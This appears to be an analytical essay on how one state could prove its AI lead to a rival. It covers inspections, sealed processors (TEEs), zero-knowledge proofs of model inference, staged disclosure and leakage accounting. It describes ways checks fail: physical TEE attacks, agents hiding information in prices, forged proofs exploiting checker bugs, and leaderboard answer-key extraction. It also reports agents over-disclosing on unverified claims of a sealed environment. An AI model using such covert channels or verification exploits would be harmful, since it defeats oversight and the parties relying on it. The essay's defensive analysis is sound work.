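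In this example, A could tolerate a careless mediator. Even with a 50% risk of a leak, it would expect to lose 3.5 months, which is less than four. B can tolerate much less doubt about the inspectors. Its confidence drops below 80% if it sees more than about a 21% chance that A controls them and that they would pass any claim. A may therefore have to accept inspectors it considers a security risk so that B will believe them.

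These figures cover a single inspection. Inspectors would have to keep returning for as long as the limit is in force to check that both sides comply, and each visit could expose A's newest methods. A mediator that can prove A's lead once may still reveal too much to monitor the agreement that follows.

### Designing an inspection for A and B

Brazil and Argentina, former nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. A joint team would address B's fear of capture, but B's own expert would go home remembering whatever was useful. B could instead nominate experts from a third country. A would need some right to reject them, as OpenAI has with Transluce's staff, but an unlimited right would let A keep out everyone competent, so a limit of three rejections might be reasonable.

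The inspectors should work on A's premises and take nothing away, which also removes the need to guard a second copy of the secrets. But A runs the computers and could show them false records. A partial answer is to select records at random, as the chemical inspectors did with buildings. If A's logs list 2,000 experiments and the inspectors choose 40 to examine in full, A would have to falsify a large part of the archive to be reasonably safe. With 200 false entries, the chance that all 40 choices miss them is about 1.4%. The inspectors would still have to recognise a false record. Sealed hardware could do some of this checking.

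The two sides should also agree on the possible reports before the inspection starts. The inspectors might have to choose one of these statements:

- The records support a lead of at least nine months.
- They support a lead of at least five months, but not nine.
- They do not support a lead of five months.
- The inspectors could not reach a conclusion, or A ended the inspection early.

Four possible statements carry at most two bits of information, and A can't remove an embarrassing passage afterwards. The last statement means the inspection can't end in silence, as it could in METR's pilot. To choose among the first three, the inspectors would also need to know how far B has got, so B would have to show them some of its own records. The fixed wording also leaves an inspector who notices something odd with no way to describe it. B might accept this if its nominee had to approve the statement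 and could insist on the last one.

The inspectors' funding and later employment also need rules. A and B could pay equal shares into a fund before the inspection, so that neither could cut off the inspectors over an unwelcome result. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A one-year ban on inspectors working for any AI developer after the inspection would outlast A's lead and remove the temptation of a job offer, although A would have to compensate them.

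Qualified inspectors would be scarce. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they assess. She also said that better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An inspector who missed this could credit A's model with results that depended on the software. The people most likely to notice are current or recent employees of leading AI laboratories, most of which are in the countries that would want the inspection.

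## Sealed computers and cryptographic proofs

State A takes a risk whenever it lets State B's experts read its records, because they can't unlearn what they read, even if they keep it secret. A computer program could read the same records, report whether they support A's claim, and then erase everything it stored about them. For some claims, A may not need to show the records even to a program, because cryptography lets A prove a statement about data without sharing the data.

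### Buyers that inspect and forget

Arrow's paradox assumes that a buyer who has seen information keeps it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption in a simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar. A buyer with a question gives a budget to an AI model that acts as their agent. Sellers' agents offer it whole passages, each with a price, from 725 research papers. The buyer's agent reads the passages, pays for the ones it wants and erases the rest before it writes an answer.

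In one experiment, agents chose among three passages, only one of which was certain to answer the question. When agents could read the passages rather than only their titles, those running on GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought the right passage alone 17–18% more often. GPT-3.5 improved by only about 5%. In the full marketplace, agents that could inspect passages gave better answers as they spent more, while the answers of agents that saw only titles stopped improving after about $50. The agents also made odd mistakes, such as GPT-3.5 often paying twice for the same information in different words. All three models are now old, and current ones would probably choose better.

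The marketplace controlled the buyers' agents and deleted any information they had not bought, so the experiments did not test whether a seller could rely on the agents to forget it. A real seller would want proof that the buyer had kept no copy.

Inspection also doesn't stop a seller from leaving things out. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give the example of an event that seems to have a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that raises the chance to 40% and a second that brings it back down to 20%. A buyer's agent that inspects only the first fact will value it more than it would value both together, so the seller has a reason to hide the second. They propose letting the agent look at further information about each offer and remember it while deciding.

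A would have the same temptation to show only flattering records, so B's agent should be able to request any record. B could also give the agent everything B's researchers know, provided the agent runs somewhere A can't read it.

### Forgetting in game theory

Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have done and learned. *Conditional Recall* adds an imaginary pill that makes a player forget chosen facts. The pill merges the player's information sets, which are groups of situations he can't tell apart, so he can no longer distinguish some situations that he could before. He knows that he took the pill, the other players see him take it, and the memory never comes back.

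The pill would let the KGB buy the list of names. The KGB would pay a third party, hold the seller in custody and check the names. The seller would get the money if the KGB wanted the names. Otherwise, its officers would take the pill to forget them, and the KGB would get its money back.

Forgetting can also benefit the person who forgets. In another of the paper's examples, a shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days and doesn't know how much the customer would pay. If the shopkeeper will remember a purchase, the customer holds back on the first day to avoid a higher price on the second. If the keenest customer would pay 1 each day, the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average when he remembers and 0.50 when he makes himself forget. Forgetting would help B in a similar way, because A will show more to a rival that can't keep what it sees.

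The paper also applies the idea to war. Each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons, the two sides negotiate, and the generals forget what they saw. Japan could have used such a pill in 1904 to show Russia its plans. But each general has to remember the terms, and the terms depend on what he saw. Forgetting protects A's method and weights, but if B's agent reports that A's model is real, B still gains the one month that comes from knowing the model exists.

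### How a sealed processor works

The nearest thing to the pill is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that runs agreed code on data its operator should not be able to read. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so whoever controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data.

Outsiders need to know which program is running inside, and they can check this through attestation. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer installed. Only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the agreed program does an outsider send data, which no other program can decrypt. *Conditional Recall* cites a measurement in which the protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by at most 7%.

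A and B could run a challenge test this way:

1. They write the testing program together, and each computes its fingerprint.
2. A sealed machine loads the program and issues an attestation, which both sides check.
3. A sends the model's weights and B sends its problems, both encrypted for that program.
4. The program runs the model and marks the answers.
5. It releases the score and erases everything else.

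Neither side sees the other's material, so B could include problems from its own current research, which it would have to leave out of an open test. A would not have to worry about distillation because the model's answers stay inside the sealed computer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a small version in *Attestable Audits* (2025), running standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a TEE so that the model's owner and the auditor did not have to trust each other.

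### A bargain inside the box

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) worked out what a TEE could do for Arrow's seller, starting with the case where there is no TEE. The seller has an idea worth ω (omega) and could earn a fraction *a* of that value by developing it alone. Because the buyer could use whatever it saw without paying, the seller discloses nothing and earns *a*ω. If the idea is worth $10 million and *a* is 0.4, the seller earns $4 million and the other $6 million is never realized.

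Each side puts an AI agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The seller's agent has the full idea and the buyer's agent has a budget. The seller's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the TEE sends the idea to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either refuses, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the whole session.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents divide the gain from the deal equally. The gain is ω − *a*ω, and the seller must also receive the *a*ω he could have earned alone, so the price is

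P = *a*ω + (ω − *a*ω)/2 = (1 + *a*)ω/2.

In the example, the buyer pays $7 million for an idea worth $10 million, and each side is $3 million better off than without a deal. The seller does best by revealing everything, because withholding anything would lower the price.

The agents may misjudge the price, but the seller's agent refuses offers that are too low, and the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay. In one calculation, where the seller's fair share is 60% of the idea's value, a buyer with no budget limit stops gaining on average once its agent's errors can reach 40% of the best possible idea's value. A budget limit raises that threshold to 60%.

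Only the inspection half of this bargain would help A, because neither a TEE nor a human mediator can hold B's concession in escrow.

A would also have to restrict what comes out of the box. In the market version, the agents can announce any price, and a dishonest buyer's agent could use the price as a code. A price in whole dollars up to a million can carry about 20 bits of information, enough for B to learn which of a million possible methods A used. A should allow only a few fixed statements, such as those suggested for inspectors, and limit the number of sessions.

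### How valuable a secret the box can protect

Real TEEs have flaws, and the companies that run them might break into their own machines. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among several providers, so that it takes at least *k* of them to reconstruct it. Suppose each provider that breaks in has a probability *p* of being caught, independently of the others, and that all *k* pay a penalty C if anyone is caught. They escape detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, in which case each receives a share ω/*k*. Stealing the secret doesn't pay if

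(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) × C.

Rearranging gives the largest value that the arrangement can protect:

Φ = *k*C(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)/(1 − *p*)^*k*.

The paper reaches the same formula, but the line before it gives the chance of detection as *p*^*k*, which is the chance that every provider is caught. The formula follows only if catching one provider is enough to expose the group.

The table uses a penalty of 10 throughout. With three providers, a 50% chance of detection protects a secret worth up to 210, while a 10% chance protects one worth only up to about 11.

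| Chance of catching each provider | One provider | Three providers | Five providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 210 | 1,550 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

When detection is unlikely, the limit is roughly *k*²*p*C, so doubling the number of providers needed protects about four times as much.

Stephenson and colleagues also made a rough estimate for the cloud computing market. They assumed five providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret, a 0.5% chance of detecting a single breach, and a penalty of $7.5 billion, their estimate of what a provider's TEE business is worth. They also assumed that conspiracies are easier to detect than separate breaches, which raises the chance of catching three colluding providers to 4.4%. These assumptions give a limit of about $1 billion. If detections were independent, as in the formula above, the limit would be about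 $340 million. Leading AI companies spend more than $1 billion a year on computing.

The limit would be lower still against a state. Intelligence agencies specialise in breaking in without being noticed, which lowers *p*. A government can order a company under its control to cooperate, keep the order secret and protect the company from lawsuits, which lowers *C*. If *p* fell from 50% to 10% and *C* from 10 to 2, the limit for three providers would drop from 210 to about 2. The secret is also worth more to a state, which values military advantage as well as money.

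A government that controls all three providers can also obtain the secret with a single decision, so in practice *k* is 1. A would have to choose providers in several countries and keep the number B could influence below *k*.

### Whether agents recognise a sealed environment

The NDAI bargain also assumes that the seller's agent will speak freely once it is safe. In March 2026, Bottazzi and Park tested this assumption on ten models (*Security awareness in LLM agents*). In each run, a model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions about one of ten inventions, and received one of four kinds of evidence about its surroundings. The researchers repeated every combination five times, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much of the invention each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

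| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It was in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It was in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in a TEE, and the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. A passed check had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, but GPT-4o disclosed 0.531 less than when it had only the verbal assurance. None of the runs used a real TEE, and the "attestation" was a tool that returned true or false. Bottazzi and Park also had to assume that a model discloses more because it feels safer.

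The rise from 0.303 to 0.445 is the most worrying result for A, because an unproven claim was enough to cause it. B could claim that a room was sealed when it wasn't, and A's agent might disclose information. A should therefore leave the job of checking the seal to an ordinary program outside the box, which releases nothing until the attestation has passed. Bottazzi and Park earlier gave a similar protection to models playing the board game Diplomacy, expecting more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

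### Proving that a warhead is real

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It doesn't require a sealed computer that both sides trust. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied the idea to disarmament in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). An inspector wants to confirm that a warhead due for dismantling is genuine, but its owner won't reveal the design.

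The inspector first needs one warhead that is certainly genuine, perhaps chosen at random from a missile on duty. The scheme then tests whether the other warhead is identical to it. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead into a grid of detectors. The detectors would normally record a picture of the inside, but the owner has secretly preloaded them with its negative. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector, the owner preloads that detector with 700, and it ends up at about 1,000. If the owner prepares the others correctly, every detector shows about 1,000.

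The inspector could have predicted that result before the test began, so he learns nothing about the design from seeing it. The random variation also reveals nothing, because the owner varies the preloaded counts at random too, and the totals scatter in the same way whatever is inside. A fake that lets 500 neutrons through would produce a total of 1,200, far outside the normal scatter of about 32.

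A dishonest owner could preload 500 instead of 700 on the detectors meant for the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead. If he swaps them, the detectors show 800 for the genuine warhead and 1,200 for the fake. The cheating goes undetected half the time in one round, but only once in 32 over five rounds. The detectors contain no electronics, so neither side has to worry about a hidden computer. In a 2016 experiment, a team that included Glaser and Goldston showed that detectors of this kind could compare two objects without revealing their shape or composition.

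A could not copy the scheme directly, because B has no model it knows to be nine months ahead to use for comparison. But A can still combine a fixed secret with a random challenge to prove how its model performed.

### Proving what a model computed

Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Checking a multiplication takes far fewer steps than doing it. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about a billion steps. Checking a claimed answer takes about three million, because the checker only has to multiply both sides of the equation by the same random list of 1,000 numbers and see whether the results agree. A wrong answer will almost certainly fail this check if the random numbers come from a large enough range.

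Modern proof systems extend such random checks to a whole model. First, A publishes a commitment to the weights, similar to a hash commitment. The model then answers a question, and A commits to all the intermediate numbers. Random challenges test whether those numbers are consistent, and added random values hide the weights. B gets a short file showing that the committed weights produced this answer to this question.

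Until recently, such cryptographic proofs were practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models in February 2026 (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

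On 2 November Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it mainly as a way for customers to check which model answered them, but also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Later that month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves a 4,096-token text from a model of about 32 billion weights for 6.4 cents.

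| System | Largest model | Time or cost of a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 388 seconds for a 7-billion-weight model | Yes |
| Sable | About 32 billion | 41–50 times as long as running the model | No |
| FlashProve | About 400 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 70–95 times as long | Yes |

The figure for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts the figure at 71–93 times the time a fast installation needs to read the same text. Sable would be a poor choice for A because its proofs leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 20,000 proofs could work out the weights completely.

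### What it would cost to prove a score

Proving a simple test score already takes little computing time. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens at about 111 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 chip, so a thousand multiple-choice questions of that length would take about two and a half hours. By default, FlashProve checks only the next token after the text, which is enough when the answer is a single letter.

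The skill A wants to demonstrate requires much longer answers. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens on one research problem, while the longest text in Solberg's tests was 16,384 tokens. Part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state could afford many more chips than these researchers used, but it would still need a system built for longer texts.

B also sees the questions and answers in these proofs. To reveal only the score, A would have to commit to the answers and include the marking in the proof. That should be straightforward for multiple-choice questions but is much harder for a research proposal, because the proof needs a rule that a computer can apply. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that researchers are still working on extending zero-knowledge proofs to informal claims.

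Song objects that systems like FlashProve don't prove what a company actually runs. Ordinary models use approximate decimal arithmetic, whose results vary slightly from one machine to another, so the proof covers a version of the model converted to whole numbers. In Solberg's tests, the original and converted versions of one model had the same most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. The difference matters to a customer who has paid for the original, but much less to B, because if the converted version scores 85%, A has a model that can score 85%. The conversion also has little effect on skill. The converted versions of the two newer models Solberg tested scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

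Song's own system checks a random sample of the original computation instead. By default it accepts a response even if just under half of the computation in a category was wrong. That setting may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but B would want a stricter one, and the proofs would then take longer. So far Song has produced complete proofs only for small models.

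The system is also meant to hide the instructions and reasoning that a company keeps from its customers. A could use this to have experts write hints into the hidden instructions, so B should insist on seeing everything the model reads. B should also require A to commit to the weights before B writes the questions, because otherwise A could train the answers into the model. With both precautions, a proof rules out human help during the test more firmly than a time limit does.

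### A proof about an unpublished attack

Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a purpose close to A's. In March 2026 its researchers announced that a quantum computer could break a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than earlier estimates suggested. They kept the circuit (the sequence of quantum operations that the attack needs) secret and published a proof that they had a circuit of the stated size and that it gave correct results on test inputs.

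The following month the security company Trail of Bits exploited errors in Google's checking program to produce a proof of an even better attack, although it had not discovered one. The cryptography was sound, and the errors, which Google corrected, did not affect Google's scientific claim. B would have to examine A's checking program as carefully as Trail of Bits examined Google's, because a valid proof shows only that the program accepted A's data.

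Competitors also learned from the announcement how small such a circuit could be. Stephenson and colleagues warn that a buyer may also ask for proof of the wrong thing. Someone shopping for a forklift might accept proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds and then receive an elephant. Similarly, if B asks only for a test score, it could miss that the model takes a month to answer each question.

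### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A TEE or a proof can show that a result came from a particular set of weights, but not what A does elsewhere. This hardly matters when A wants to prove its strength, because A has access to the tested model even if it normally uses another. B would still have to consider whether A had stolen the model or borrowed it from an ally.

Once A and B agree to limit training, the same gap becomes serious. A could submit a weak model for every test and keep a stronger one in another building. To rule this out, B would need to know where A's chips are and what they are running.

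Proofs about training might eventually help. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving calculations on a sample of 512 tokens took from about 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. A full training run processes trillions of tokens. Even a complete proof of one run would not show that A had carried out no others.

### Who makes and guards the hardware

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that installed the signing key, so a TEE, as Song puts it, moves trust to the manufacturer. American companies design most of the processors that offer TEEs for AI. If A were the United States, B would suspect that the US government could get a manufacturer to sign a false attestation. China, in A's position, would have to load its weights onto an American-designed chip.

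A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem, since A can produce it on its own machines and B can check it independently. The proofs also rely on safer mathematics. FlashProve and Sable use hash functions, whereas Intel signs its attestations with the elliptic curve P-256. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported affect that curve, as outsiders suspect, someone who knew the attack might forge an attestation without touching the machine.

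Physical attacks are the other weakness of TEEs. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a machine and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat TEEs from leading manufacturers. Intelligence agencies have far more money, time and skill than a university laboratory. Nvidia's stated protections for the H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article on a commercial proof service.

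The location of the sealed computer therefore matters. In B's territory, B could try to extract the weights, and if it succeeded, A would lose almost its entire nine-month lead. In A's territory the weights are safe, but A could try to forge the result. A neutral country would have to guard the machine against both. If A thought there was a 10% chance of losing the weights there, it would expect to lose about 1.8 months of its lead, including the month that B gains from knowing the model exists. A valued the training limit at four months, so it could accept this risk, and any risk up to about 37%.

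A would probably still prefer to hold the test on its own territory, with B's guards watching the machine from delivery until the end of the test. B could bring ten identical computers, let A choose one at random for the test, and leave the other nine for A's engineers to take apart. If B had tampered with only one, A would have a one in ten chance of picking it. If B had tampered with all of them, A would have nine chances to find out, though its engineers might miss a change hidden deep inside a chip every time. A should destroy the computer used in the test afterward, because it has held the weights.

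## Disclosing in stages and counting the leakage

Each sealed test reveals little, but State B will probably want to see several before it accepts a limit on training, and more once the limit is in force. State A therefore has to decide what to show first, what to ask for at each stage, and how much of its lead it can accept losing in total.

### Why a single sale fails

In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) studied a firm that might hire an agent for a project. The agent knows whether she is competent and can prove it, but the firm can learn this only from her evidence. Unlike the sellers in Anton and Yao's model of partial disclosure, she has no bond and no enforceable contract.

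In a simplified example with invented figures, a competent agent would earn the firm $10 million and an incompetent one would lose it the same amount. The firm thinks there is a 25% chance that she is competent, so it will not hire her without evidence.

If the agent proves her competence first, the firm has the evidence and no reason to pay for it. If the firm pays first, it will offer at most $2.5 million, because it sees only a 25% chance that the evidence will lead to a $10 million gain. An incompetent agent would take the same payment and then fail the test. The competent agent gets at most a quarter of what her competence is worth to the firm.

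### Giving some evidence away and selling the rest

The agent does better if she can divide her evidence into tests. A competent agent passes every test, while an incompetent one passes an easy test fairly often and a hard one rarely.

She begins with a free test that an incompetent agent would pass one time in three. If she passes, the firm's confidence that she is competent rises from 25% to 50%, the point at which it expects to break even by hiring her. She can't charge for this test because the firm gains nothing from either result. If she fails, it won't hire her, which was already its plan, and if she passes, it expects only to break even.

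But the firm is now close to hiring someone with an even chance of losing it $10 million. It would pay up to $5 million for a test that exposes every incompetent agent, because half the time the test would save it $10 million. The competent agent has doubled her income by giving away the first test.

She can earn still more by selling the remaining evidence in two parts. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 29.3% chance that she will fail the next test. It pays $2.93 million, 29.3% of the loss it might avoid. If she passes, its confidence in her rises to 70.7%. The final test again has a 29.3% chance of exposing her, so the firm pays another $2.93 million. The competent agent collects both payments, while many incompetent agents fail the first paid test and never receive the second.

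| How the agent provides her evidence | What a competent agent earns |
|---|---|
| One sale at the start | $2.50 million |
| A free test, then one sale | $5.00 million |
| A free test, then two sales | $5.86 million |
| A free test, then four sales | $6.36 million |
| A free test, then ten sales | $6.70 million |
| A free test, then a very large number of tiny sales | Almost $6.93 million |
| Through a mediator | $10 million |

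If a competent agent would earn the firm W and an incompetent one would cost it C, the limit for tiny sales is

C × ln((W + C)/C),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the firm starts out too doubtful to hire her. With W and C both at $10 million, she can approach 69% of the full value. If a bad hire would cost the firm $30 million, the free test has to raise its confidence to 75%, but she can then earn up to $8.63 million. A seller of evidence earns more when a mistake would hurt the buyer more.

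She can't get the full $10 million by herself, because the firm always pays some incompetent agents before a test exposes them and lowers its prices to compensate. Hörner and Skrzypacz found that she can get the full amount if a mediator pays her only after she passes. The firm then never pays an incompetent agent and can offer a competent one up to $10 million.

### When staging pays

Dividing the tests did not make the firm pay more on average. If it starts out 50% confident, it expects to pay $5 million whether it buys one test or two. Two tests only shift money from incompetent agents to competent ones. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025), in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement*, point out that a seller who did not yet know her own type would be indifferent between selling one test and selling two.

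In their own model, the seller has no private knowledge. Selling in stages raises the seller's expected income whenever seller and buyer start with different beliefs, but not when they start with the same ones.

In their example, a manager must decide whether to update a firewall, and the right choice depends on whether the company's data are safe or vulnerable. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The manager is 90% sure which is true, so complete information would raise his chance of being right only from 90% to 100%, and he would pay at most 0.1 for it. The seller thinks the two possibilities are equally likely.

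The seller first offers a free test, which always gives a warning if the manager's opinion is wrong and does so one time in nine if it is right. After a warning, the manager is no longer sure either way and will pay 0.5 for complete information. He expects a warning 20% of the time, so he still expects to pay 0.1. The seller expects a warning five times in nine, and therefore an income of 5/18, or about 0.28.

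More rounds raise the seller's expected income, but only up to a limit, which in this example is below 0.5. Extra rounds stop helping once the two sides have settled their disagreement, even if neither yet knows the whole answer. A regulator whose opinion lay between theirs would expect the manager to pay more than he had planned, and might ban free samples to protect him.

In both models, the seller gains from disclosing in stages because she expects the next test to go better than the buyer does. A is in that position if it knows its model is strong and B suspects a bluff. If A isn't sure how the model will do on B's problems, it has much less to gain from dividing the evidence. B should treat a free demonstration with some care, since A chose it to make B want the next one.

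*Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) gives another reason for several rounds. The seller can earn as much as possible from a single exchange if the buyer must complete the deal, or if the buyer's private information is unrelated to the seller's. If the buyer can walk away and the two sides' information is related, the seller sometimes needs several rounds of partial disclosure and payment. Both conditions hold here, because B can walk away and its laboratories' results are related to A's.

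A price can reveal what the seller knows. A buyer who sees a high price for a report may guess what is in it and refuse to pay. If A asks for a much stricter limit in April than it did in March, B may infer, without giving anything in return, that A has made a discovery.

### Which evidence to separate

Splitting evidence helps only if each part means something by itself. Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel (2026), in *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit*, illustrate this with a landowner who wants to sell to builders. The land is worth 1 if it is stable enough to build on and 0 otherwise, and everyone thinks there is a 75% chance it is stable. The owner can secretly buy an engineer's report and show it to the builders only if it is favorable.

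If the builders don't expect a report, they will pay 0.75 without one. A good report would raise the price by 0.25, and the owner has a 75% chance of getting one. The engineer can therefore be certain of a sale only if he charges less than 3/16.

Suppose the land is stable if it either has no sinkholes or is compact enough, and each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. One good result therefore proves the land is stable. The engineer can sell a separate report on each condition for almost 1/8, or almost 1/4 in total. But if a taller building needs both conditions, one good report doesn't prove the land can support it, and splitting the evidence no longer raises the engineer's guaranteed income above 3/16.

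Haghpanah and colleagues studied the engineer's income, but A can use the same distinction. If a high score on B's research problems and a solved mathematical problem would each be enough to impress B, A can ask for something in return for each. If B will not act until it knows that the model both writes good code and chooses good experiments, A would get nothing for showing only the first. A should show the two together, or find a test that covers both and leaks less.

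### What changes between states

The free first stage carries over fairly well. A would give away enough to make B undecided between racing and accepting the limit, and only then ask for something in return. B would have reason to make small concessions for further evidence, since it could lose a lot by accepting a limit because of a bluff, or by racing against a country that really is nine months ahead.

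The last stage is harder. The agent in the model loses nothing by taking the final test, so she may as well take it once the firm has paid. But A loses part of its lead with each disclosure, so after B's last concession A would rather withhold the last piece of evidence. B can foresee this and refuse to make that concession. If both know that the tenth round is the last, A then gains nothing by keeping its word in the ninth, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. A and B can make this breakdown less likely by leaving the number of rounds open.

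Unlike the sellers in these models, A also intends to stop before B has everything. In *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017), a firm trains a novice who works in exchange for the training and can leave at any time. The firm first teaches him enough, for free, to produce 1/e (about 37%) of the efficient output. He works for the rest, and eventually knows everything the firm does. In the 2013 version, Garicano and Rayo explain that he stays only because he expects to learn more.

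B would have the same reason to leave once A had shown everything it planned to. Suppose each round of restraint sets B back half a month, and the evidence A still plans to provide is worth two months of progress to B. B will then accept at most four more rounds. A has an advantage over the firm here, because the training limit would bind both countries. B may keep to the limit because A does, so A's disclosures only have to last until the two sides reach an agreement.

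Concessions are harder to divide than payments. B can pause its training for a month instead of a year, but a one-week pause barely slows its work if it uses the computers for experiments in the meantime. Other concessions, such as signing a treaty or admitting inspectors, come all at once. If the talks fail, B can resume training, but A cannot take back what B has learned. In the early rounds, A should prefer concessions that keep some value whatever happens later, such as a list of B's largest data centres that A can check against satellite photographs.

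Small stages do limit what an unreliable partner can take. Xu (2021), in *A model of gradual information disclosure*, considers an expert who can share what she knows with an investor or use it herself. Some investors always cooperate, while others may betray her. By disclosing gradually, she reduces the harm a disloyal investor can do and learns from his behaviour over time which kind he is. A could learn about B in the same way, by checking whether B removed any recordings from the first session. But a disloyal B might behave perfectly while the stakes were small and wait for something worth stealing, so A could infer little from a clean record in minor rounds about how B would behave in a major one.

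### Leakage as a running total

Suppose A loses 5% of its remaining lead in each round. After *n* rounds, it has 0.95^*n* of its original lead, which is 77% after five rounds and 36% after twenty. A nine-month lead would shrink to about seven months after five rounds and a little over three after twenty.

This calculation can underestimate the loss because it assumes that each loss is smaller than the one before, so A never loses its whole lead. If A instead loses 5% of its original lead in each round, nothing is left after twenty rounds.

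| Rounds | Left if each round takes 5% of the remaining lead | Left if each round takes 5% of the original lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

B also keeps everything it learns, and two harmless facts can be revealing together. Suppose A mentions in March how much computing its whole project used, and in May how much the final training run used. Neither figure alone would help B much in building the model. But B can subtract one from the other to learn how much computing A used for experiments, and so whether to put its own chips into many small trials or one large run. Someone who checked only the May disclosure would have seen no reason to stop it.

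Losses can also overlap. In the invented case, the estimates of 1.5 months for test scores and two months for samples of the model's research both include the month B gains from learning that the model exists. If A releases both, it should count that month only once, for a total of 2.5 months rather than 3.5, unless the scores and samples reveal more together than they do separately.

### What can be bounded mathematically

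Differential privacy gives computer scientists a strict way to add up some kinds of leakage. It limits what anyone can learn about a single record from statistics published about a collection of records, usually by adding random noise to the results. A release has a privacy loss of ε (epsilon) if changing any one record would change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

These losses add up, a property computer scientists call composition. Twenty releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 2. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A's records include a particular experiment. One such release could raise B's confidence to at most 52.5%, and twenty to at most 88%. These limits hold even if B chooses each question after seeing the last answer and combines the results with everything else it knows.

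For many small releases, a more refined calculation gives a lower total than simple addition. A thousand releases with a loss of 0.01 each add up to 10, but the refined total is about 1.8 if A accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails.

Differential privacy would help A hide whether it ran a particular experiment, but not its training method, because the technique protects individual records while letting general patterns through. Researchers can use it to publish the finding that smoking causes cancer without exposing any patient. Likewise, if a pattern runs through a thousand of A's experiments, B could learn it from statistics that strongly protect each one. The guarantee also weakens when a secret affects several records. A privacy loss of 0.1 for one record becomes 10 for a group of 100, which is practically no protection.

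A second body of work concerns scores in machine-learning competitions, where organisers rank entrants by their results on hidden test data and entrants can usually submit many times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies how entrants may start to fit their submissions to the hidden data instead of getting better at the task.

The simplest attack, which needs no skill, is to change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the organiser reports exact scores, an entrant can work out the whole answer key this way after 1,001 submissions. He can also raise his score with fewer. If he submits 500 random answer sheets, reverses every answer on those that score below half, and takes a majority vote on each question, the combined sheet should score about 71%, even though he knows nothing about the subject.

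Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, so entrants learn nothing from most small changes. Blum and Hardt proved that the reported scores stay accurate even when entrants adapt to earlier results. The method also withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions from Kaggle, a competition website.

An entrant with several accounts gets more feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. It also grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving the error requires about eight times as much data.

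In a test of A's model, this guarantee would mainly protect B. If B reuses hidden problems, A could use each score to tune its model to them and appear to improve. B should bring new problems each time, or report only large improvements. It should also treat all of A's laboratories as one entrant, since they can share what they learn.

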